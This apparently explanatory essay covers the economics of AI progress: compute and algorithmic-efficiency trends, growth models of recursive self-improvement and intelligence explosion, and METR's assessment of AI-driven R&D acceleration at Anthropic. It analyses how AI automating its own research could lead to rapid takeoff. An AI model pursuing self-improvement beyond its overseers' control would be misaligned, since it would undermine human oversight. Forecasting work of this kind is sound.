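Suppose a cheap model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time, a frontier model costs $10 and succeeds 90 percent of the time, and a person spends $30 worth of time checking each attempt. Each completed task then costs $64 with the cheap model and about $44 with the frontier model. If software does the checking for free, the costs fall to $4 and about $11. Frontier prices are therefore easiest to justify where mistakes are expensive to find.

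Both trends matter to the claim that each improvement costs more and delivers less. The falling price helps a business that automates routine letters, but a company that wants to build superintelligence has to pay the rising one. The falling price also makes that spending harder to recover, because competitors can soon offer last year's best performance for a fraction of its original cost.

### How fast algorithms improve

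Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled, and so has the developer's effective compute on the same chips.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the rate of algorithmic progress from more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which a model with the same number of parameters, trained on the same amount of text, could reach a lower loss in later years. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

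*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a much higher estimate of how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones. A commenter objects that the result depends on two or three models, chiefly Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people believe Meta and xAI used enormous amounts of compute on these models to make up for inefficient methods.

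A hypothetical example shows how this inflates the estimate. Suppose the first model to reach some score uses 100 units of compute, although the best methods available at the time could have reached it with 20. A year later, another developer reaches the same score with 5 units. The compute used to reach that score has fallen 20-fold, but the best available methods have improved only 4-fold. The 20-fold figure is useful for predicting how soon competitors will catch up with a leader, but the 4-fold figure is a better guide to the pace of the frontier because it is closer to what the leader gains from a year of research.

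Efficiency also depends on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from a published estimate that efficiency grew 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The main innovations, which they tested on small models, accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and they estimated that the other innovations in the literature added less than another 10-fold. Most of the remaining gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over the previous design grows with compute, so part of what looks like a steady improvement in ideas came from using the transformer at ever larger scale.

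Josephson explains in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that people who debate a rapid, software-driven takeoff disagree about whether important algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones. If they do, researchers could keep finding them through experiments on small models even if compute stopped growing. If researchers need very large models to see the benefit, a shortage of compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

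In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) found that uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty in his forecasts. Better data on that rate may be coming. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI shared in November 2026 how the perplexity of its pre-trained models, a number calculated from their loss, had improved over time. Outsiders could calculate efficiency at the frontier directly if they also had the matching compute figures.

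### Does each unit of progress cost more?

In *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas compared AI progress with research spending and found that each unit of progress now costs more. They also used two economic models and, according to Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

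*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the source of the earlier figures on Moore's Law, models a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Growth on the ECI sped up 1.9-fold in 2024, so if research spending rose by more than that, each further gain on the index cost more than before.

Capital spending gives a crude check. At 14 ECI points a year, the four large companies' $410 billion in 2025 comes to about $29 billion per point, and their plans for 2026 come to about $52 billion per point. Much of this money pays for serving customers and for businesses other than AI, so these figures are not estimates of what a point costs, but the increase is consistent with Garicano and Imas. Spending per point would also rise if ECI points followed the logarithm of effective compute, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that anything has gone wrong in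 the laboratories.

It is harder to establish how much of the acceleration came from inputs. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that Garicano and Imas find faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, but they leave open how much came from AI itself. A finding in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* fits this account. In April 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. These models gave developers a new use for compute at a time when they were buying much more of it.

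In its study of Anthropic, METR wrote that it could "confidently determine" that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's acceleration in late 2025. According to Hyperdimensional, some sceptics replied that Anthropic's progress seems to come from compute spending that is growing even faster than its capabilities. Both claims can be true if the extra compute went mostly to experiments or to running AI assistants for the company's researchers.

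When a company pays for a million hours of work by AI agents, it is unclear whether to credit the gains to the money or the AI. An economist can record the cost as research spending, and an engineer can record the results as a contribution by AI, so any division of the gains depends partly on bookkeeping. The finding that each unit of progress costs more holds however the gains are divided, as long as research spending includes the cost of the agents.

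### Are ideas in AI research getting harder to find?

Economists often describe research with an equation that *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies to AI. If A is algorithmic efficiency and E the compute used for research, then

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ/A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra research compute helps, and β (beta) sets how much harder each improvement makes the next one. If β is above zero, ideas are getting harder to find, and a fixed amount of research compute produces slower and slower efficiency growth. To keep efficiency (A) growing at a constant rate, research compute (E) has to increase enough that E^λ grows as fast as A^β.

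If research compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, a rough estimate of β/λ is ln 5/ln 3, or about 1.5. The ratio is 0.7 if efficiency grows tenfold and 2.3 if it only doubles. Garicano and Imas's conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find holds in all three cases, because β must be positive if a constant growth rate requires ever more research compute. How *quickly* ideas are getting harder to find depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows, which is disputed. The calculation also leaves out researchers' labour, and whether AI can supply it is a separate question.

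Some economists doubt that ideas are getting harder to find in the wider economy. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, report that American companies now obtain more patents per unit of research input than before, but that the companies' growth, after accounting for their patents, has declined. The same could be true in AI, with researchers finding as many improvements as ever while each one adds less to a model's abilities. The cost of further progress depends on how much ability a given amount of research adds, so it is the same whether improvements are becoming harder to find or each one is adding less.

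### What a hardware slowdown would do

Suppose progress follows the logarithm of effective compute, and hardware grows fivefold a year while algorithms improve threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. If hardware growth falls to 1.5-fold and algorithms continue as before, effective compute grows only 4.5-fold a year, and the pace of progress falls to log 4.5/log 15, or about 56 percent of what it was. The last column of the table shows the equivalent in ECI points if the original pace was 14 points a year.

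| Case | Hardware growth | Algorithm growth | Effective compute growth | Pace | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 5× | 3× | 15× | 100% | 14 |
| Hardware slows | 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 56% | 7.8 |
| Algorithms slow too | 1.5× | 1.3× | 2× | 25% | 3.5 |

The third case follows from the research equation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments and that researchers' labour is unimportant. Algorithmic efficiency then eventually grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of research compute. The logarithm of 1.5 is about a quarter of the logarithm of 5, so slowing compute growth from a factor of 5 to a factor of 1.5 would eventually cut the pace of algorithmic progress to about a quarter. The decline would be gradual because researchers could keep finding improvements with their existing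 chips.

The truth probably lies between the last two rows, because researchers can also make progress by thinking of better experiments. At five ECI points per doubling, the doubling time of the 80 percent time horizon would rise from about 4 months to about 8 in the second case and 17 in the third. Progress would slow but not stop in either case, and forecasts that extend the recent trend would be far too early.

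If a dollar buys 40 percent more compute each year, a company with a flat budget gets 1.4-fold hardware growth, close to the 1.5-fold in the second and third rows. Those rows therefore describe roughly what would happen if spending on AI hardware stopped rising but did not collapse.

### Power, chips and money

Power plans leave room for several more years of fast growth. Epoch AI projects that a $500 billion programme to build AI data centres in the United States will exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. At the time of that projection, 0.3 gigawatts were running in Abilene, Texas, and six more sites were under construction. To reach 9 gigawatts in three years, the programme's capacity would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year. Its compute would grow faster than that, because newer chips do more calculation per watt.

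Builders could miss that schedule, and one programme cannot represent the whole industry. Epoch AI's broader 2024 study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest limits. That is four times the compute of the run that would use up the stock of public text, so text could run short before electricity does.

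Almost all the computing power behind AI models comes from chips made by one foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI, so an accident, blockade or war there could abruptly cut hardware growth. China's position gives some idea of how much access to advanced chips matters. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

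Memory chips are a narrower bottleneck. A model that writes one token at a time spends much of its time moving numbers out of memory, so a chip with more arithmetic power but the same memory may produce little more text. In October 2025 SK Hynix, a leading maker of memory for AI chips, said customers had already bought its entire output for 2026. The shortage has evidently not stopped growth. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so part of the industry's growth comes from systems that get more agent work out of the same amount of arithmetic.

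Money looks like the limit most likely to force a slowdown. If the four large companies' investment kept growing by 77 percent a year, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of current US GDP. Spending growth will almost certainly slow before then. Epoch AI finds that five companies own over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, so a few boards of directors could slow it quickly.

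How much investment AI can support depends on how much it earns. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimated what future would justify current investment. In their scenarios, AI makes up between 8 and 39 percent of the economy by 2030. Even 8 percent of the American economy would be about $2.5 trillion a year, roughly 18 times the combined revenue that press reports give for OpenAI and Anthropic. The $2.5 trillion would also include chips, cloud services and other companies' products, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but revenue would have to keep growing very fast.

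Investors still seemed willing to wait in November 2026, when Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Their patience could run out before the technology reaches any limit. Hanson expects that disappointing revenue could lead to a market crash and large cuts in AI development. *AI #196* mentions a sharp fall in the market that November.

Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One reason to expect this is the end of cheap increases in reinforcement learning. Another is the arithmetic of capital spending, although that fits a slowdown at the end of the decade at least as well as one in 2027. Investment plans and chip shipments in 2026 show no sign yet of hardware growth falling to 1.5-fold. If it does, the table suggests that ECI gains would drop below about 8 points a year, unless algorithms improve faster than they have so far.

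## When AI research by AI would speed up or fade out

Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His argument leaves open how long each improvement would take. If every machine took twice as long as the last to design its successor, machines would keep improving, but more and more slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and points out that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the self-improvement process runs short of something it needs.

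Computer chips are the best-known evidence that ideas become harder to find. Bloom and his colleagues found an 18-fold rise in research effort, which built up over roughly 20 doublings of chip density, so each doubling needed only about 16 percent more researchers than the one before.

That rise is too small to undermine Good's argument. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI doing the research behind Moore's Law, so that each doubling of computing speed also doubled the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one, the third half a year, and the whole series four years. If each doubling took 16 percent more work than the last, the total would be just under five years. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives better reasons for doubting this scenario: chip progress has also needed growing amounts of capital,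 new generations of chips take time to produce, and physics sets a limit.

### The growth equation and its threshold

The research equation from the discussion of costs can describe the whole loop. Here R stands for research effort of every kind, while m (the benefit of extra effort) and b (the rate at which ideas get harder to find) replace λ and β:

growth rate of A = constant × R^m/A^b

A is the level of AI, which most of these models measure as algorithmic efficiency. If b is 1 and a fixed number of people do the research, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the last.

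Now suppose AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^m, because there is more research, and divides it by 2^b, because ideas are harder to find, so each doubling takes 2^(b – m) times as long as the one before. The table uses b = 1 and assumes the first doubling takes a year.

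| m | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 11.2 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in all three rows, yet progress fades in one, holds steady in another and accelerates in the last. The outcome depends on whether m is larger than b, not on diminishing returns alone. When m is 0.5, progress still slows, but each doubling takes only 1.41 times as long as the one before, compared with twice as long if the number of researchers never grew.

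In the bottom row, any number of doublings would fit into about 3.4 years. Mathematicians call this a singularity, a point in time at which a quantity becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this to happen. The usual claim is that such a curve could fit for a while, just as exponential growth often fits the early part of an S-curve.

If R only counts researchers, m should be no higher than 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. An explosion then requires either that b be below 1 or that AI researchers become more intelligent as well as more numerous. Ord regards models based on efficiency as a lower bound because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

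The ratio m/b is the inverse of β/λ, which the earlier calculation estimated from compute alone. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures that also cover researchers' labour. The number of staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, so research effort, weighted by cost, grew roughly threefold a year.

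Estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for all stages of training combined. The ratio m/b is about 0.4 at the lowest estimate, 1.0 at threefold growth, and 2.1 at tenfold growth, so the published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

### What if the chips run short?

Those ratios assume that more AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. AI researchers might get by with few chips if they designed experiments more carefully and tested ideas on small models. But if every promising idea needs a huge training run, most of a million AI researchers would spend their time waiting for chips.

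The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows how much research effort grows when the number of researchers rises but compute stays fixed, assuming both inputs start with equal weight.

| Increase in researchers | Effort if σ = 2.58 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4.6× | 3.2× | 1.8× |
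| 100× | 35× | 10× | 2.0× |
| 1,000× | 330× | 32× | 2.0× |

With a σ of 0.5, adding researchers can never more than double research effort. Patel estimates that an automated researcher working at ten times human speed, including nights and weekends, would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person. Fifty times as much labour would multiply research effort by about 19 in the first case and by slightly less than 2 with a σ of 0.5.

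Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of compute and staff changed as the price of compute fell relative to wages. The companies bought so much more compute that wages fell as a share of spending, as happens when a company can replace one input with another. They estimated σ at 2.58.

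They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models had grown so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, which reversed the result. The new estimate was –0.10, an impossible value but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. If compute and labour are complements, software improvements alone can cause an explosion only if ideas get *easier* to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

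Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, one per company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that their second estimate in particular could be badly wrong if this ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

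In the middle case, σ = 1, only labour's share of the research effort counts towards the loop. If compute supplies two-thirds of the effort, the ratios of 0.4, 1.0 and 2.1 fall to about 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. A moderate compute bottleneck would then prevent an explosion driven by more AI researchers alone, even on the most favourable estimate of efficiency growth.

AI could ease the compute bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is informative enough, the same chips can run a thousand useful tests instead of one. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change whether an intelligence explosion occurs. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

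### Feedback through chips and revenue

AI can help design better chips, and an AI company that earns more can buy more of them, so the stock of chips does not stay fixed as some models assume. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for further research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

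Loops that are too weak separately can be strong enough together. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the condition, the strengths of the loops are added, and the total has to exceed 1. For example, better algorithms might contribute 0.6, training compute and data bought with extra revenue 0.3, and extra compute for research 0.2. The total would be 1.1, although the software loop alone would fade out.

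In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a similar argument in World Commerce Review, puts the threshold for fully explosive growth at 13 percent task automation. This surprisingly low figure assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 (σ = 1) between the tasks that AI and people perform, so tasks that only people can do never hold up the rest completely. With stronger bottlenecks, growth would trail off unless AI took over new tasks quickly enough.

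The six years also begin only once software research is fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop, and leave them out of their main estimate. A smaller version of these economic loops already runs inside AI companies, where rising revenue helps pay for chips. But as long as investors supply much of the money, chip purchases can grow faster than revenue alone would support.

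### How long one round takes

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, but a company has to build a new model before that model can work on its successor. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. Rewriting the software around a fixed model can take seconds, improving pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

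The table shows the total time in months if every round doubles A and the first round takes a year.

| Rounds completed | Every round takes 12 months | Each round takes half as long as the last | Rounds halve, but never take less than a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 48 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 8 | 96 | 23.9 | 26.5 |
| 16 | 192 | 24.0 | 34.5 |

If each generation of AI takes at least one month, there is no singularity, because only finitely many rounds can happen in any period, whereas infinitely many could fit into two years without a minimum. Ord proves that this holds however much each round adds, as long as the amount is finite. He thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero, since the fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

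Growth can still be very fast with a minimum generation time. Doubling every month, for example, is 4,096-fold growth a year. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would speed up as AI shortened each round, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off. The limits of intelligence itself could cause the levelling off, or the training data or type of algorithm could cause it much earlier. He also points out that if AI only made research ten times as fast, every year would bring a decade of progress without changing the shape of the curve.

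### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the ECI, an index of AI capability, raised the productivity of AI research and development by at least 15 percent. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the gain has been around 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, or about 60 percent of the required gain. They also see signs that the gain per point is rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

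Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, so the two estimates are not independent. His evidence for a weak loop includes OpenAI's records of real research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human intervention only 86 percent of the time.

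At 14 ECI points a year, a gain of 9 percent per point multiplies research productivity by about 3.3 every year. If Naam's range refers to the same 15 percent threshold, it corresponds to 1.5 to 3 percent per point, which multiplies productivity by roughly 1.25 to 1.5 every year. The dispute is therefore largely about how much AI already helps researchers.

How often a model succeeds without intervention is an imperfect measure of how much it helps researchers. A model that needs correcting every 15 minutes may still save a researcher most of a day's work. Patel expects AI to improve at research much as it did at mathematics, because many research results are easy to check. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake. His estimate predates METR's study of Anthropic, which, according to Hyperdimensional, found the speedup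 on well-specified tasks.

The estimate of 9 percent has the opposite weakness. Faster coding does not necessarily raise research productivity by the same amount, particularly if engineers then have to wait for chips. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called its calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The strength of the loop can also change. Suppose two processes each account for half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the compute that process needs, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to cause temporary growth spurts. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert similarly accepts that self-improvement is real but argues that it does not lead to a fast takeoff.

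Ord's mathematics implies that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an intelligence explosion without strong assumptions about what happens later. Visible acceleration is also an unreliable warning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes AI self-improvement with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, which is above 1 when improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. The number can pass 1 before acceleration becomes visible, and progress can be rapid while the number is still below 1.

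### Superintelligence without an explosion

A loop that cannot sustain itself still adds to progress. In a loop at 60 percent of the self-sustaining threshold, each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large. If the loop's strength stays constant, the improvements eventually add up to 2.5 times the original one. At 10 to 20 percent of the threshold, the total is only 1.1 to 1.25 times the original.

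In his introduction to Naam's post, Noah Smith wrote that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" with or without an intelligence explosion. At a steady 14 points a year, the best ECI score would rise by about 185 points between September 2026 and the start of 2040, or 4.5 times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. At 3.5 points a year, the slowest case in the earlier table on hardware, it would rise by about 47 points, slightly more than that gap.

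Smith's argument assumes that something will keep the pace of progress steady once spending growth slows. Naam suggests that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the current pace. If so, steady progress depends partly on a weak feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI, and the slower cases become more likely if that loop does not strengthen.

It also assumes that progress on benchmarks will extend to most other intellectual work. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could become much better at optimising algorithms while improving more slowly at the broader tasks that matter to the economy. Ord doubts that current methods would succeed, even with unlimited compute, where there is no clear way to rate the output. If he is right, the index could keep rising for years while AI remained worse than the best people at work that depends on judgement.

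## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Evidence from inside AI companies is mixed. In November 2026 METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon chart, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because its staff use AI. But when researchers at OpenAI and Google give their companies' models real tasks that would take a person only 9 to 16 minutes, the models fail about one time in five.

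### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. Zvi, who quotes much of the report, says the team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

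Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Some of the recent scores belong to models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the codenames of three of them, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's technical document for an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, reported a 1.7-fold acceleration. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

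The confidence interval covers only statistical error under one way of analysing the data. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement is "around twice", but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Work that used to take Anthropic a year would now take about nine months if the figure is 1.3, or four months if it is 3.

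The index also consists of well-specified tasks, which software or another model can grade. METR acknowledges that progress could be slower on work that is harder to define. According to Zvi, METR's staff did not start out expecting a dramatic result, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

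### Was Anthropic catching up?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam objects that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the leaders. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the field for a while, partly by adopting methods others have shown to work.

Suppose the industry's best models improve by a steady 15 points a year. A company that gained 10 points a year while falling behind and then 19 a year while catching up would have sped up 1.9-fold, but its faster pace would be only 27 percent above the industry's. METR found a somewhat similar pattern when it included models from all developers, which lowered its estimate of the acceleration from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold.

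METR considered two explanations for the difference, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which could make the industry's earlier progress look faster than it was. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low.

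Catching up can explain a company's gains only until it reaches its competitors' level. Anthropic's unreleased models are therefore the best test of Naam's objection, because if they are ahead of every other company's models, Anthropic had nobody left to copy when it built them. Outsiders can't check this, since competitors have unreleased models too. The estimate of 1.4 seems a sensible lower figure, though it would still mean a considerable speedup.

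### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tried to rule out other causes of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. That leaves open how much came from spending on experiments and AI assistants. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. From this, METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent.

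METR reached this percentage by judgement rather than by a formula, and it applies only to the pace of progress in October 2026. Other causes probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. Anthropic said the research advances behind Mythos, its big step forward in the spring, came without significant help from the AI of the time.

The table shows what an 80 percent share would mean at different rates of acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, Anthropic would still be moving at 1.18 times its old pace.

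| Pace compared with before | Pace without AI | How many times as fast AI makes progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 3.0 | 1.40 | 2.1 |

Progress can therefore be twice as fast as it used to be but less than twice as fast as it would be without AI. This helps explain Anthropic's position in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company thought AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR reviewed the company's report as well and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

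The choice of baseline matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company reaches it when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. That baseline is stricter than the average rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

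### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the full report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Cotra, the missing material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Zvi says it also includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He also promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would share its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against its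 safety policy.

A company may want its progress to look fast if it is about to sell shares, or slow if its safety policy imposes duties once progress doubles. Because of the redactions, readers can't judge whether either motive affected the evidence, though METR could disclose when its findings depended on something Anthropic had removed. The hidden evidence may not be decisive anyway. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

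The same caution applies to METR's finding on bottlenecks. The team saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would stop progress in the next twelve months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times over eleven weeks as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

### Are the staff really 12 times as productive?

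In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not necessarily speed up the company.

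In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. METR also cited its own research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In the best-known example, a METR trial from 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, yet afterwards believed that it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the trial has little bearing on how much today's models help, but it does show that people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower.

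Records of code don't rely on self-assessment. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) nevertheless argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. He presents this as his own opinion, which others at METR dispute, and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

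New code is probably not worth as much as old code. Having to type every line gave people a reason to write only what was needed, and coding agents remove that reason.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra works backwards in three steps from METR's estimate to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

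AI progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing as before and the overall pace of progress doubles, algorithms have to supply the whole increase. Algorithmic progress must then become three times as fast if it used to contribute half of overall progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to contribute two-thirds. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 times, because both the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

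Second, Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of labour when compute is fixed. Labour must then be 4 to 9 times as productive to make algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast.

Third, faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need an even larger boost to maintain it. Cotra arrives at a boost of about tenfold, meaning that each researcher works as though they had ten days for every day that passes outside, but she says that substantially more or less is plausible. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would duplicate each other's work or wait for it to be finished.

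The result depends heavily on the second step. The table shows how productive labour must become under different assumptions about its importance.

| Labour's weight in research | For algorithms to improve 2× as fast | For algorithms to improve 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2.8× | 5.2× |
| One half (Cotra's assumption) | 4× | 9× |
| One third | 8× | 27× |

A smaller acceleration would also require a much smaller increase in labour productivity. If progress is 1.4 times as fast and AI supplies 80 percent of the increase, then under Cotra's assumption of equal weights, algorithmic progress must be about 1.6 times as fast and labour about 2.7 times as productive. The choice between METR's estimates of 1.4 and 2 therefore matters more to this argument than the gap between them suggests.

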